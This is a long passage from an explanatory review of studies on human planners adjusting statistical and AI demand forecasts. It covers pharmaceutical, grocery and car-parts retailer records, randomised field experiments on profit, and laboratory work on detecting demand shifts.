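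The direction of an adjustment has been a more reliable guide than its size to whether it improves the forecast. Petropoulos and his co-authors used the records of a multinational pharmaceutical company, where 50 managers in 37 countries adjusted monthly forecasts between October 2004 and October 2006. The smaller half of the adjustments left the average error almost unchanged. The next 25% by size raised it by 1.1%, and the largest 25% raised it by 7%, the reverse of the pattern at the four supply-chain companies. Both results make sense if size mainly magnifies whatever the planner got right or wrong. A big cut after a lost contract removes a lot of error, while a big increase based on hope adds a lot. Whether large adjustments help on average then depends on which kind a company's planners make more often.

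### Why cuts do better than increases

Planners work among people who mostly want higher forecasts. Sales staff want stock to be available, senior managers want growth, and an empty shelf brings more complaints than a full warehouse. In research from 2007 that Fahimnia and colleagues cite, 63.9% of forecasters thought that forecasting too little cost more than forecasting too much. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that forecasters may discount bad news because they want sales to rise or want to give senior managers an acceptable figure.

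Targets for stock availability also push forecasts up. Suppose monthly demand for a product is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. A company that wants enough stock in 98.5% of months needs about 143 units. The forecast should still be 100, and the other 43 units are safety stock. But in earlier experiments, forecasters raised their forecasts in response to availability targets even when they were told to predict the most likely demand and rewarded for accuracy. A planner who moves a quarter of the way from 100 to 143 adds about 11 units to the forecast, and the company then adds its safety stock on top.

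Fahimnia and colleagues repeated the test with 313 participants in Australia and the Netherlands, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. High targets led to more overforecasting during promotions than at other times. The researchers found no compelling evidence of less overforecasting for perishable products, which they had also expected because the surplus goes to waste.

Planners also often have firmer evidence for cutting a forecast than for raising one. *Effective forecasting for supply-chain planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on four company cases, found that planners used market intelligence much less effectively when it pointed to higher demand than when it pointed to lower demand. A plausible reason is that bad news tends to come with numbers. When a supermarket drops a product, it gives a date, and the maker can't lose more than the supermarket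 was buying. A promotion or a hoped-for contract has no such limit on the sales it could add, and the people who report it often want it to succeed. Planners who cut a forecast also have to defend the lower number to their colleagues, so they are likely to wait for good evidence.

Some of the advantage of downward corrections may have nothing to do with planners' knowledge. Daily sales of a single product usually include many quiet days and a few busy ones. Suppose a shop sells 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 jars of a sauce on five days. The average is 2, and a model fitted to minimize squared error will forecast about that. A planner who knows nothing about the coming days and cuts every forecast to 1 brings it closer to sales on three of the five days and lowers the average absolute error from 1.6 jars to 1.4. Raising every forecast to 3 brings it closer on only one day and increases the average absolute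 error to 2.2. Both changes increase the average squared error. A company that scores its planners by absolute error should therefore check whether its model tends to forecast more than a typical day's sales before it credits them for their cuts.

### An AI model that planners seldom overruled

The pharmaceutical company's software based its forecasts only on past sales, so managers had plenty of other information to add. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied corrections to forecasts from a model with more inputs. Its data, from a large European grocery retailer and a leading AI provider, covered 30 million forecasts for 2019, each for one SKU in one shop on one day.

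The planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, making about 1.5 million adjustments, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the Hamburg logistics university where two of the researchers worked. Half of the adjustments improved the forecast, but on average they did not improve accuracy.

| Company records | Forecasts adjusted | Adjustments that helped | Effect on average error |
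|---|---|---|---|
| Household products, Davydenko and Fildes | 69% | 57% | 10% lower |
| Pharmaceuticals, Petropoulos and colleagues | 98% | 49% | 2% higher |
| Groceries, Khosrowabadi and colleagues | about 5% | about 50% | no gain |

The grocer's planners changed about one forecast in twenty, which by frequency puts them close to the monitoring role. Their success rate was about the same as the pharmaceutical managers', even though those managers changed nearly all of their forecasts. The comparison is rough because the companies, products and models differed. A better model also leaves less to correct, so a success rate of half may be harder to reach against the grocer's AI than against the pharmaceutical company's software.

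A success rate of one half is also better than blind guessing unless the adjustments are tiny. Suppose a model's errors have a bell-shaped spread around zero with a standard deviation of 20 units, and a planner tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 20 units. The adjustment helps only if demand differs from the model forecast in the chosen direction by more than 10 units, which happens about 31% of the time. The grocer's planners therefore probably knew something useful, but their failures reduced accuracy about as much as their successes improved it.

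Large increases were a big part of the problem. Planners made them more often than large cuts, and the increases were often inaccurate, while the cuts were generally more accurate. KLU gives the example of a planner who doubles the AI's forecast for one shop and day. If the planner raises the forecast from 20 units to 40, the change helps only if the shop sells more than 30, which is 50% more than the AI forecast. Halving the forecast to 10 helps whenever sales are below 15, which is only 25% less than the AI forecast.

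Khosrowabadi and colleagues used a random forest to find out what prompted the adjustments. A random forest combines many decision trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. A decision tree splits cases by one question after another, such as whether the product is fresh and whether it is on discount, until it has groups with clearly different outcomes. The researchers then fitted a single decision tree to see how the factors worked together. They did this twice, once for whether planners made an adjustment and once for how good it was.

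Price, freshness and discounts had the most influence on whether planners changed a forecast. Planners paid more attention to expensive products, for example, and were more likely to change the forecasts for them. Checking a forecast more carefully makes sense when a mistake would be expensive, but it doesn't give the planner any new facts, and a high price or a short shelf life is not an irregularity. The planners left most forecasts alone, as the monitoring view recommends, but they seem to have chosen which ones to change largely by what was at stake and much less by what the model had missed.

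This also led to double counting. KLU reports that planners tended to overcompensate for effects, such as weather or a discount, that the AI had already considered. Suppose a shop usually sells 40 tubs of ice cream on a Saturday, and the model forecasts 60 for a hot one. The planner sees the weather report and raises the forecast to 80, not knowing that the model has already added 20 tubs for the heat. The researchers therefore recommend more exchange between retailers and AI providers, so that planners understand how the system makes its forecasts. In this example, a screen showing how many of the 60 tubs were due to the heat would help the planner avoid the mistake.

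An adjustment for a discount can also be too big when the model has left the discount out. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study of a manufacturer whose managers could have improved forecasts during promotions but often adjusted by too much. They also cite experiments in which forecasters misread the information from models that already included promotions, and also adjusted too far. Both mistakes appear in the records as forecasts that are too high, but they need different remedies. Suppose a discount sells an extra 20 pots of yoghurt and planners add 35 to the forecast. If the model left the discount out, the best multiple *k* of their adjustment is 20/35, or about 0.57, so the company should shrink the adjustment. If the model already included the discount, *k* is zero and the company should drop the adjustment.

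The grocer's planners did much better when they had knowledge that the AI system could not access. Hoberg puts the chance of a better forecast in such cases at more than 70%, and gives local events and competitors' actions as examples. A street festival might double the sales of cold drinks at one branch for one day, which a model that learns from hundreds of branches cannot predict. Similarly, a manager might know that the rival shop across the road will be closed for a week. These examples are similar to broken-leg cues, and they are the clearest support in the grocery study for letting planners intervene.

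The data behind the 70% figure covered products, weather and holidays, and neither the paper's abstract nor the university's summary mentions a record of festivals or competitors' closures. The researchers may therefore have found a group of adjustments that did unusually well and inferred that planners had local knowledge in those cases. If the figure comes from the decision tree, which searches for groups with unusual success rates, it would probably be somewhat lower on new data. It is also a rate per adjustment, and nothing indicates how many of the 1.5 million adjustments belonged to such cases. If they were rare, the success rate for all the other adjustments was still close to half.

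### Reacting to the system's errors, and to one's own

Planners also respond to what they believe is producing the forecast. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. In the experiments, participants learned that the forecasts came from either an AI or a conventional model, and the forecasts were either poor or improved over time.

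In the laboratory, the AI label had no significant effect by itself. Both there and at the retailer, people made larger adjustments when forecasts were poor, and the label made this reaction stronger. In both settings they also adjusted less as the forecasts improved, so they noticed when a system was getting better. The researchers attribute the stronger reaction to people expecting more of AI and being more disappointed when it fails.

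The sharper reaction can help or harm, depending on the error. If a system forecasts 10% too high every week, planners are right to cut its forecasts, and a sharper reaction would help those who had been cutting too little. If the system missed by 40 units because of one unusual week, the best response is to do nothing, and a stronger response adds more error. McKinley and his co-authors measured the size of people's adjustments, but their reported results don't establish which kind of error was more common.

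A retailer that switches systems may face the problem at a bad time, because planners probably expect the most from a new AI system before anybody has corrected its early faults. Rebekah Brau, one of the researchers, warns that new technology can disrupt a planning process that was working reasonably well, causing more volatile stock levels, higher costs and emptier shelves. Her co-author John Aloysius wants companies to train planners to step in only when they know about a special event that the system's data doesn't cover, such as a supplier's strike, a weather event or a competitor's supply problems. But weather was among the factors that the European grocer's planners counted twice. A company therefore has to base its list of good reasons to intervene on its own model's inputs, because a list borrowed from another company could encourage double counting.

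The pharmaceutical managers had a different problem, which was how to respond after one of their adjustments went badly wrong. Petropoulos and colleagues measured each adjustment by the ratio β = *a*/*s*, where *a* is the adjustment and *s* is actual demand minus the model forecast. The remaining error is |1 − β| times the model's error, so a β of 1 is a perfect correction and any β between 0 and 2 makes the forecast more accurate. A negative β means the manager adjusted in the wrong direction.

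Suppose the model forecasts 100 packs and demand is 110. A manager who raises the forecast to 105 has a β of 0.5 and halves the error. Raising it to 120 gives a β of 2 and an error as large as the model's, and raising it to 140 gives a β of 4 and triples the error. The researchers call an adjustment a big loss if it more than doubles the model's error, which happens when β is below −1 or above 3. They also count any adjustment to an exactly correct forecast as a big loss.

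Of 18,192 adjustments, about a quarter were big losses. A big loss might be expected to make a manager more careful with the same product the next month, or to cause an overreaction in the other direction. Neither was the usual response:

| In the following month | After a big loss | After any other adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment among the largest quarter | 30% | 23% |
| Another big loss | 33% | 23% |
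| Error of adjusted forecasts, compared with the model's | 14.2% higher | 1.7% lower |

After a big loss, the managers also tended to repeat the direction of their mistake. Correcting the last error meant adjusting down if the forecast had been too high and up if it had been too low. After an ordinary month, a small adjustment was about equally likely to go in the correcting direction or the opposite one. After a big loss, the chance that it went in the correcting direction was only about 30%, based on the fitted equation. A manager who had forecast far too much in May was therefore likely to raise the forecast again in June.

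Petropoulos and colleagues tested three explanations that would make this behaviour more reasonable. First, managers might have raised forecasts on purpose because running out of a medicine is worse than having too much of it. But they lowered 42% of the forecasts they changed, and a standing fear of shortages should lead to steady, moderate increases rather than occasional very large ones. Second, managers might have expected an exceptional month to balance itself out. The model's errors should then have been unusually large just before a big loss, but they were slightly smaller than average. Third, managers might have known about a real event but got its date wrong. The event's late arrival should then have made the model's errors larger, but they were also below average after two big losses in a row.

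The researchers conclude that managers made bold changes based on unreliable or misread information, and stuck to them after sales figures contradicted them. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, since the records don't give reasons for the adjustments. The definition of a big loss also allows a more mundane explanation. An adjustment of 20 packs more than doubles the error if the model missed by 5, but not if it missed by 40. Big losses will therefore recur month after month on products that the model forecasts well, even if the manager ignores the previous result. The model's below-average errors around big losses also fit this explanation. Part of the apparent stubbornness may be a habit of making large adjustments to forecasts that didn't need them.

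The managers' adjustments still contained some useful information. When the researchers halved every adjustment made after a big loss, the forecasts went from 14.2% worse than the model's to 3.5% better. If the adjustments had contained no information, halving them would have reduced the harm but still left the forecasts worse than the model's. With halved adjustments, the forecasts were 6.2% better than the model's after large overshoots and 2.1% better after large adjustments in the wrong direction.

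Together, the pharmaceutical records and the results of McKinley and colleagues suggest that people may be quicker to react to a system's errors than to their own. The two studies covered different companies and kinds of forecast, and nobody has compared the two reactions directly in either set of records. A company could do so by showing its planners the errors of the model forecast and their final forecast side by side every month, and checking which they respond to.

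### What records cannot settle without random assignment

In all of these company records, planners chose which forecasts to change. In a series of company studies from 1986 onwards, Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that forecasters tended to revise the forecasts that would otherwise have had the largest errors. Adjusted forecasts could therefore be less accurate than untouched ones even if every adjustment had reduced the error.

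If a company saves the model's original forecast, an analyst can score both that forecast and the planner's adjusted one against the same sales. This comparison shows whether past adjustments helped, but not how planners would do under a different rule. At the four supply-chain companies, large adjustments helped more than small ones, but telling planners to make larger adjustments probably wouldn't help much. Planners made large changes when they had strong information, and the instruction wouldn't give them better information.

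The forecast can also change the sales that the company later uses to score it. Suppose a shop's model forecasts demand for 20 loaves, a planner cuts this to 10, and the bakery sends 12. Twenty customers want a loaf, but the till records only 12 sales because the shop runs out. The planner's forecast looks wrong by 2 loaves and the model's by 8, although the model was exactly right. When deliveries follow the forecast closely, a bad cut can therefore look like an improvement. A bad increase is easier to detect because it leaves loaves unsold. This may explain part of the advantage of downward adjustments, but sales records can't show how much unless they also include when the shelves were empty.

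Planners at the retailer that switched to AI made larger adjustments overall to the AI system's forecasts than to the old system's, whereas the AI label by itself made no significant difference in the laboratory. The label may matter more at work than in an experiment, but the forecasts themselves also changed, and planners may have had less practice with the new system. The field study, which McKinley and colleagues call "quasi-natural", had no group of planners who received the new forecasts under the old name, so it cannot separate these causes.

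Statistical methods can make up for some of this. *When and how to adjust statistical forecasts in supply chains?* (Wibowo, 2024) uses causal machine learning to find the best policy for reviewing forecasts. This method estimates the effect of an intervention by comparing cases that were alike beforehand. Such comparisons generally work only if the records contain everything that influenced both the planner's decision and the later demand. Outside knowledge influences both, and it is missing from the records almost by definition. If one planner raised a forecast after a customer's phone call and another left a similar forecast alone because no one had called, the two cases would look alike in the data but would not be comparable, because the call was not recorded.

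A company can get a cleaner answer by applying only a random half of its planners' corrections. Planners would still enter every correction as usual, with a reason for each. Deliveries would follow the model in one half of the cases and the planners in the other, so the company could compare stockouts and leftover stock as well as forecast errors. It could also compare profit, which *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* measured in a randomised field experiment at a spare parts retailer.

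## Three studies at car-parts retailers

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a randomised test of this kind at an American retailer of replacement car parts, and measured profit rather than forecast error. They later ran another experiment with a colleague, and a separate team analysed stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer. The accounts of the three studies don't name the companies, so some of the results may come from the same company.

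Demand for car parts is hard to forecast because there are so many products and each sells so rarely. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article about the 2020 experiment, explains that hundreds of car models are on sale in the United States, each with about 30,000 parts, and that most parts fit only one model. Car-parts retailers sell through their stock only about once a year. A driver whose car has broken down won't wait for a back order, so a shop that lacks the part loses the sale.

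### Vetoing the tool's decisions

The retailer had a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store, using data including local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. It flagged weak products for removal, to free shelf space for others. The merchants, who chose the stock for stores across the country, kept more than half of the products the tool flagged.

For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others that it picked at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

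The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products in their growth stage (those that had recently come to market), but lowered it for mature and declining products, which make up the vast majority of car parts. For example, if growth products earned 3% of the profit, a 23% gain on them would add only 0.7% to the total, and a 6.7% loss on everything else would produce the overall result.

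Kesavan and Kushwaha think the merchants did well with new products because they could ask the suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealership, which buys them from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows which parts are selling well before other retailers have much sales history. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers exchange this kind of information all the time. It is outside knowledge in the strict sense, because the tool had no way to obtain it.

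For an old part, the tool already had years of sales data from the retailer's own stores, so a supplier could add little. The losses on mature and declining parts therefore fit the view that planners should mostly leave a well-calibrated model alone. George Mason University suggests letting merchants choose which products the company carries and having the algorithm decide which stores get them. This would use what merchants learn from suppliers and spare the merchants thousands of decisions about individual stores.

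### Changing the forecast instead

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele, 2025) tested another division of work, in which merchants changed the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm and the algorithm then made the stocking decision. This time, the merchants' changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone.

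The opposite result may have occurred because a forecast lets a merchant express a small disagreement. Suppose an algorithm would remove a part from 50 stores because it predicts less than one sale a year in each, and a merchant has heard that demand will be 20% higher than predicted. If the merchant vetoes the removal, the part stays in all 50 stores. If the merchant instead raises the forecast by 20%, the algorithm can apply that information store by store. Expected sales might pass one a year in ten stores, so the algorithm would keep the part there and remove it from the other 40. However, neither experiment directly compared vetoes with forecast changes, and the products and algorithms may also have differed.

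The experiment involved 24 merchants and covered 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*, report that the average SKU was added to about five stores and removed from about 21. The main analysis had 454,252 observations, but only about a tenth remained when the researchers excluded products with no sales. The merchants still raised profit in that smaller sample, and also when the researchers assumed higher or lower costs of holding stock, limited the influence of extreme results, or ignored profits from leftover stock.

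The appendix also tests whether the merchants' adjustments contained enough information to justify their size, using the same condition as E(*as*) > ½ E(*a*²). The adjustments had a variance of about 2,361, so their covariance with the model's errors had to exceed 1,181. That covariance, counted as positive when the adjustments moved the forecast towards demand, was 2,065. The adjustments therefore reduced the variance of the forecast error by about 1,768. The best multiple *k* was 2,065 / 2,361, or 0.87, so the merchants adjusted slightly too much, but shrinking their adjustments by 13% would have increased the reduction by only about 2%. The pharmaceutical managers had gained far more from having some of their adjustments halved.

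Recorded sales may make these figures look better than they should, as with the bakery's loaves, because cutting a forecast can itself reduce sales. The profit comparison is less prone to this problem. A part earns nothing at a store that should have kept it but didn't, so if merchants cause many such losses, their group of products will earn less than the automated group.

These merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, so they weren't in a monitoring role. Their changes averaged 17% for the more profitable half and 13% for the rest. They still raised profit, which counts against the idea that frequent intervention must do harm, although most of their changes contributed little.

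### Where the extra profit came from

Kesavan and colleagues explain the differences between products with a framework based on people's motivation, opportunity and ability to do a task well. Merchants are more motivated to take care over products that earn a lot. They have more opportunity to add something when a product has a short sales history, and they are better able to do so when its supplier is large, because large suppliers know more about the market.

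The 10% of SKUs with the highest gross margin produced 66% of the total gain from the merchants' changes, and the top 20% produced 97%. The top 30% produced 107%, because changes to SKUs between the 10th and 40th percentiles lost money. Changes to the remaining products made no clear difference. A retailer that had let merchants adjust only the top 30% would have raised the average gain from 4.92% to roughly 5.3% and avoided most of the work. The researchers could identify this cutoff only after seeing the results, so a retailer that applied it in another year would probably gain a little less.

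"Gross margin" here means a product's profit per unit multiplied by its unit sales in the year before the experiment. The more profitable half of the products had almost the same average profit per unit as the other half, but sold many more units. The finding is therefore mostly about parts that sell often, and it doesn't show that merchants are better at forecasting parts with a high profit per unit.

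Product age made the largest difference. When the researchers analysed all three characteristics together, the extra gain for growth products was 0.46 standard deviations of profit, compared with 0.05 for products from large suppliers and 0.03 for high-margin products. Forecast errors followed a different pattern:

| Products | Squared error with automation | Squared error with merchants' changes | Statistically significant difference |
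|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 | No |
| Growth | 5.98 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | No |
| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 | No |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 | No |

The merchants cut the average squared error for growth products by 61%, to about the same level as for established ones. But only 521 of the 17,476 SKUs were growth products, and the appendix's averages for the two groups imply that automation covered about one SKU in seven. The comparison for growth products therefore includes only roughly 80 automated SKUs, and a few badly forecast ones could have raised their average error a good deal.

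### When a less accurate forecast earns more

Among established products, the merchants' changes barely affected the average squared error but clearly raised profit on the high-margin half. They reduced squared error by 0.55 for that half and increased it by 0.53 for the low-margin half, although the increase wasn't statistically significant. These effects nearly cancel in an average that weights every product equally, but not in profit, because the top 30% of SKUs brought in 91% of the gross margin across the whole experiment. A retailer can therefore gain from more accurate forecasts for its main products even if its forecasts for hundreds of minor ones get worse.

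A more accurate forecast can also be less profitable for a single product, because forecasting too low and too high cost different amounts. Suppose yearly demand for a part is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, and a shop stocks exactly the number it forecasts. Each lost sale costs $60 in profit, and each leftover unit costs $20 in storage and tied-up money.

| Forecast and stock | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Average yearly cost |
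|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1.2 | 2.0 | $48 |
| 3 units | 1.4 | 3.0 | $36 |

The forecast of 3 is less accurate by both measures, but it saves the shop $12 a year. With 2 units in stock, the shop risks losing one or two sales. Stocking a third unit would prevent most of those losses, though the shop would pay for some extra leftovers. If the costs were reversed, to $20 for a lost sale and $60 for a leftover unit, the average cost would be $48 for a forecast of 2 and $76 for a forecast of 3.

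Planners still shouldn't inflate their forecasts, because a good inventory algorithm adds the safety margin itself. It would order 3 units from the accurate forecast of 2. If the planner has already raised the forecast to 3 as a safety margin, the algorithm may order 4, which would raise the average cost to $40.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editorial in the same journal issue as the 2025 experiment, concludes that forecast accuracy isn't a sufficient measure of an algorithm's performance and that profit matters more. That is right for a retailer deciding whether to keep its merchants involved. But accuracy is better evidence of whether merchants know something about demand, because profit also depends on how the algorithm turns forecasts into stocking decisions.

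### Stocking recommendations and pressure from shop owners

In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole describe their study of individual stocking decisions. The retailer they studied supplied nearly half a million different parts, but an average store had room for about 25,000. A predictive model recommended parts for thousands of stores, and a handful of managers could override it. The researchers used the company's records for one product category and did not run a randomized experiment.

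Managers overrode the model in 48% of decisions. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were overrides that the managers probably shouldn't have made, and that in another 10% the managers left the recommendation alone when they could have improved it. These figures imply roughly the following division of all decisions:

| | Recommendation needed changing | Recommendation was best left alone |
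|---|---|---|
| Managers overrode it | 10% | 38% |
| Managers accepted it | 10% | 42% |

Only about one override in five was justified. The managers overrode about half of the recommendations that needed changing, but nearly half of those that didn't, so across the category they were hardly better than chance at choosing which to override. They were correct 53% of the time. If the table is right, accepting every recommendation would have been correct about 80% of the time.

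This scoring may underrate the managers. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024), by the accountancy association that commissioned the research, describes a good override as one that anticipated a change in the model's estimate of the part's chance of selling within three months. If a manager knew something that the model never picked up, the estimate might not change, and a sensible override could count as a mistake. The measure also ignores money, so a missed sale of an expensive part counts the same as a missed sale of a cheap one.

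The managers' judgment was more useful when the model had little history to work with or demand was volatile. In these cases they were better than the model at anticipating changes in a part's chance of selling. But they overrode the model only slightly more often for such parts. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand. A 10% increase in the odds would raise an override rate of 48% to only about 50%.

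The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones. Managers told the researchers that independent owners seemed more concerned about cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both kinds of store, but only 7% of overrides at company stores were downward, meaning that the manager rejected a part the model had recommended stocking. At independent stores, 37% were downward, and the quality of decisions fell because managers often rejected parts that would probably have sold.

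Downward adjustments usually do better than upward ones in company forecasting records, but the cuts for independent stores were unusual because they came from owners who wanted to spend less on stock. An owner's wish to spend less gives the manager a reason to reduce the order but is not evidence that demand will be lower. The owner's choice may still be sensible, since a part that is likely to sell can be a poor use of a small shop's cash. A company can respect that choice by leaving the forecast alone and recording the owner's spending limit separately.

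The researchers suggest changing the owners' incentives, for example by supplying parts on consignment. The owner then pays for a part only after selling it, which removes most of the reason to resist slow-moving stock. *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, an earlier conference paper from the study, found a similar problem among analysts inside the company. Those who were accountable for specific outcomes tended to go along with their evaluators' views, and made worse judgments as a result.

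Managers kept away from the owners would miss things that the owners know and the model doesn't. According to AICPA & CIMA, analysts who dealt more with independent owners and had broader jobs made better overrides. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023) also reports that generalists, such as sales managers, did better than specialists whose main job was planning the range of stock. Seniority and length of service made no difference. A sales manager probably hears more about local customers than a planning specialist does, but also has more reason to keep the owners happy. Managers are more likely to use what owners know about demand, without adopting their preferences about stock, if they have to name a fact about customers before overriding the model.

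### Why new products went differently in China

At the car-parts retailers, people improved decisions about new products. But in Revilla and colleagues' experiment at the Chinese online retailer, full human intervention more than doubled the two-week percentage error for new products.

The Chinese and car-parts results conflict only in part, because in China only intervention in all six steps did harm. The car-parts merchants could change one decision in 2020 and one input in 2025, which is closer to the two-step arrangement. That arrangement had no clear effect in China, whereas the car-parts retailers saw a large gain. Both the 2025 experiment and the Chinese one had few new products in the groups that matter most here.

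"New" also means different things in the two industries. A new shampoo has never been sold before, but a car part can be new to a retailer after dealerships have been fitting it for years under warranty. The merchants could therefore ask someone who had already seen the demand, while the Chinese planners had to predict how customers would respond to an unfamiliar product. The planners could ask colleagues in marketing, but those colleagues had launch plans rather than sales figures and probably hoped the product would succeed.

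The Chinese model may also have had better information about new products. Revilla and colleagues expected it to learn about them from related products, but their description of the system doesn't show how much it did. The weekly forecast it received from the retailer probably mattered more. An online retailer knows which launches it plans to promote, and if its forecast already reflects those plans, a planner who raises the model's forecast for the same launch counts the promotion twice. The car-parts tool had data on local registrations and weather, but no figures from dealerships or manufacturers.

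A decision about whether to stock a part also tolerates larger forecast errors than a decision about how much to ship each week. Suppose a store should carry any part that will sell at least once a year. For one part, the model forecasts half a sale a year, a merchant forecasts nine, and the store sells three. The merchant's forecast is three times actual sales and further off than the model's, but only the merchant's forecast would lead the store to stock the part. If a planner at a shampoo company forecasts three times the actual demand, the company ships three times as many bottles as it needs.

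The choice of measure could also explain part of the difference. The Chinese experiment used percentage error, while the car-parts experiments measured profit. The 2025 experiment also found lower squared error for growth products, so its favourable result doesn't depend on profit alone. But the same adjustments can reduce squared error and raise percentage error. Suppose a model forecasts 20 units for each of two new products and a planner raises both forecasts to 60. If one product sells 100 units and the other sells 10, the planner's changes reduce the total squared error from 6,500 to 4,100 but raise the average percentage error from 90% to 270%.

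Workload is a weaker explanation. The 24 car-parts merchants shared about 15,000 products, or more than 600 each, while the 15 Chinese planners had about 18 each in the full-intervention group. But the Chinese planners had a forecast every week for each product, with six steps at which they could change something, so they had many more chances to react to noise. Incentives may also have mattered. The Chinese planners worked for the company launching the products, while the merchants bought from outside suppliers and had less reason to hope that any particular part would succeed. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so we can only guess at their effect.

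The difference in information seems the most likely main cause, because it also explains why the merchants' overrides lost money on mature parts in 2020, when the tool had its own history to work from. The supplier in China could check how much the measure contributed by recalculating its results for new products, once with squared error and once with the cost of lost sales and leftover stock. If full intervention still did badly, being able to ask someone who has already sold the product would be a better reason for a planner to intervene than the product's age.

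## Laboratory tests of detecting change and using outside knowledge

A planner in the monitoring role must notice that demand has changed and judge how far to move the forecast. Errors in these two tasks are hard to tell apart in company records. If a planner adds 50 units and demand stays flat, the planner may have seen a change that never happened, or may have heard about a real event and overestimated its effect. In a laboratory, researchers create the changes themselves, so they can work out the best response to the information participants have seen and compare it with participants' actual responses.

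### Noticing a change

Companies both overreact and underreact to signs of change. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives the examples of Xerox, which moved substantial resources to a new way of making computer chips that never caught on, and the bicycle maker Schwinn, which dismissed the mountain bike as a fad.

To study such mistakes, they used two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. A computer began each round by drawing from the red urn and could switch permanently to the blue urn before any draw. Participants saw the balls one at a time and, after each one, estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The urns represent the old and new levels of sales, and each ball represents a week's sales figure.

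The correct answer depends on how often switches happen and how different the urns are, as well as on the balls. Participants could see both facts on the screen throughout. Let *p* be the probability, before a draw, that the switch has already happened, and let *q* be the chance of a switch before each draw. Let *d* be how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. After a blue ball, the odds that the computer has switched are

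*d* × (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

Suppose switches are rare (2% per draw) and the urns are similar, with 60% red balls in one and 60% blue in the other. The probability that a switch has occurred is then 3% if the first ball is blue, and only 13% after three blue balls in a row. If the chance of a switch is 20% per draw and the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, the probability is 69% after one blue ball and 96% after two.

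Massey and Wu expected people to react mainly to the balls they saw and too little to the conditions that produced them, a tendency they called system neglect. People would then tend to overreact when changes are rare and the signals noisy, and to underreact when changes are common and the signals clear. In the first experiment, 40 participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, but the size of their mistakes fitted the prediction. According to the fitted model, they treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as 10%.

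The second experiment gives the clearest evidence, because the researchers used different sequences of balls with the same correct answer. With similar urns and a 5% chance of a switch, three red balls followed by three blue ones mean a 41% chance that the computer has switched. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red also means a 41% chance if one urn is 80% red, the other is 80% blue, and the chance of a switch is 15%. The three blue balls in a row look much more like a change, and participants were generally too quick to see a change in stable, noisy conditions and too slow to see one in unstable, clear conditions. Most comparisons fit this pattern for 29 of the 32 participants.

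In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have begun predicting blue once the chance that it would come from the blue urn passed 50%. On average, they first predicted blue when this chance was only 11% in the most stable and noisy condition, and 90% in the most unstable and clear one. Both figures probably exaggerate the students' error. In the clear condition, the urns are so different that one blue ball can raise the chance from about 20% to over 75%, so even a perfect observer would begin well above 50%. In the noisy condition, the red urn still produces 40% blue balls, and some participants may have guessed blue without believing that anything had changed.

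Massey and Wu found that system neglect was strongest early in the first experiment but lasted to the end. In preliminary work on learning, participants improved only slightly with experience.

### The same mistake in demand forecasts

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen tested system neglect with demand series in *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011). *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and repeats the main test. Demand in each period included a temporary shock, which affected only that period, and in some series also a permanent shock, which shifted demand in all later periods too. Participants forecast demand for the next period and earned more for accurate forecasts.

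The best forecast moves part of the way from the last forecast towards the latest demand:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (demand − old forecast).

The correct weight α depends on the typical size of the permanent shocks, *c*, relative to the temporary ones, *n*. With *W* = *c*²/*n*², it is

α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/*W*)).

Without permanent shocks, the correct weight is zero, because the latest error contains only noise. When permanent shocks are four times as large as temporary ones, it is 0.94. Katok and colleagues tested these two cases with 135 students in Dallas and 139 in Michigan:

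| Series | Correct weight | Original study | Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, no permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Unstable, large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Suppose the forecast was 500 units and demand was 520. In the stable series, the next forecast should still be 500, but the original participants' weight would raise it to about 508. In the unstable series, the next forecast should be about 519, but their weight would raise it only to 514.

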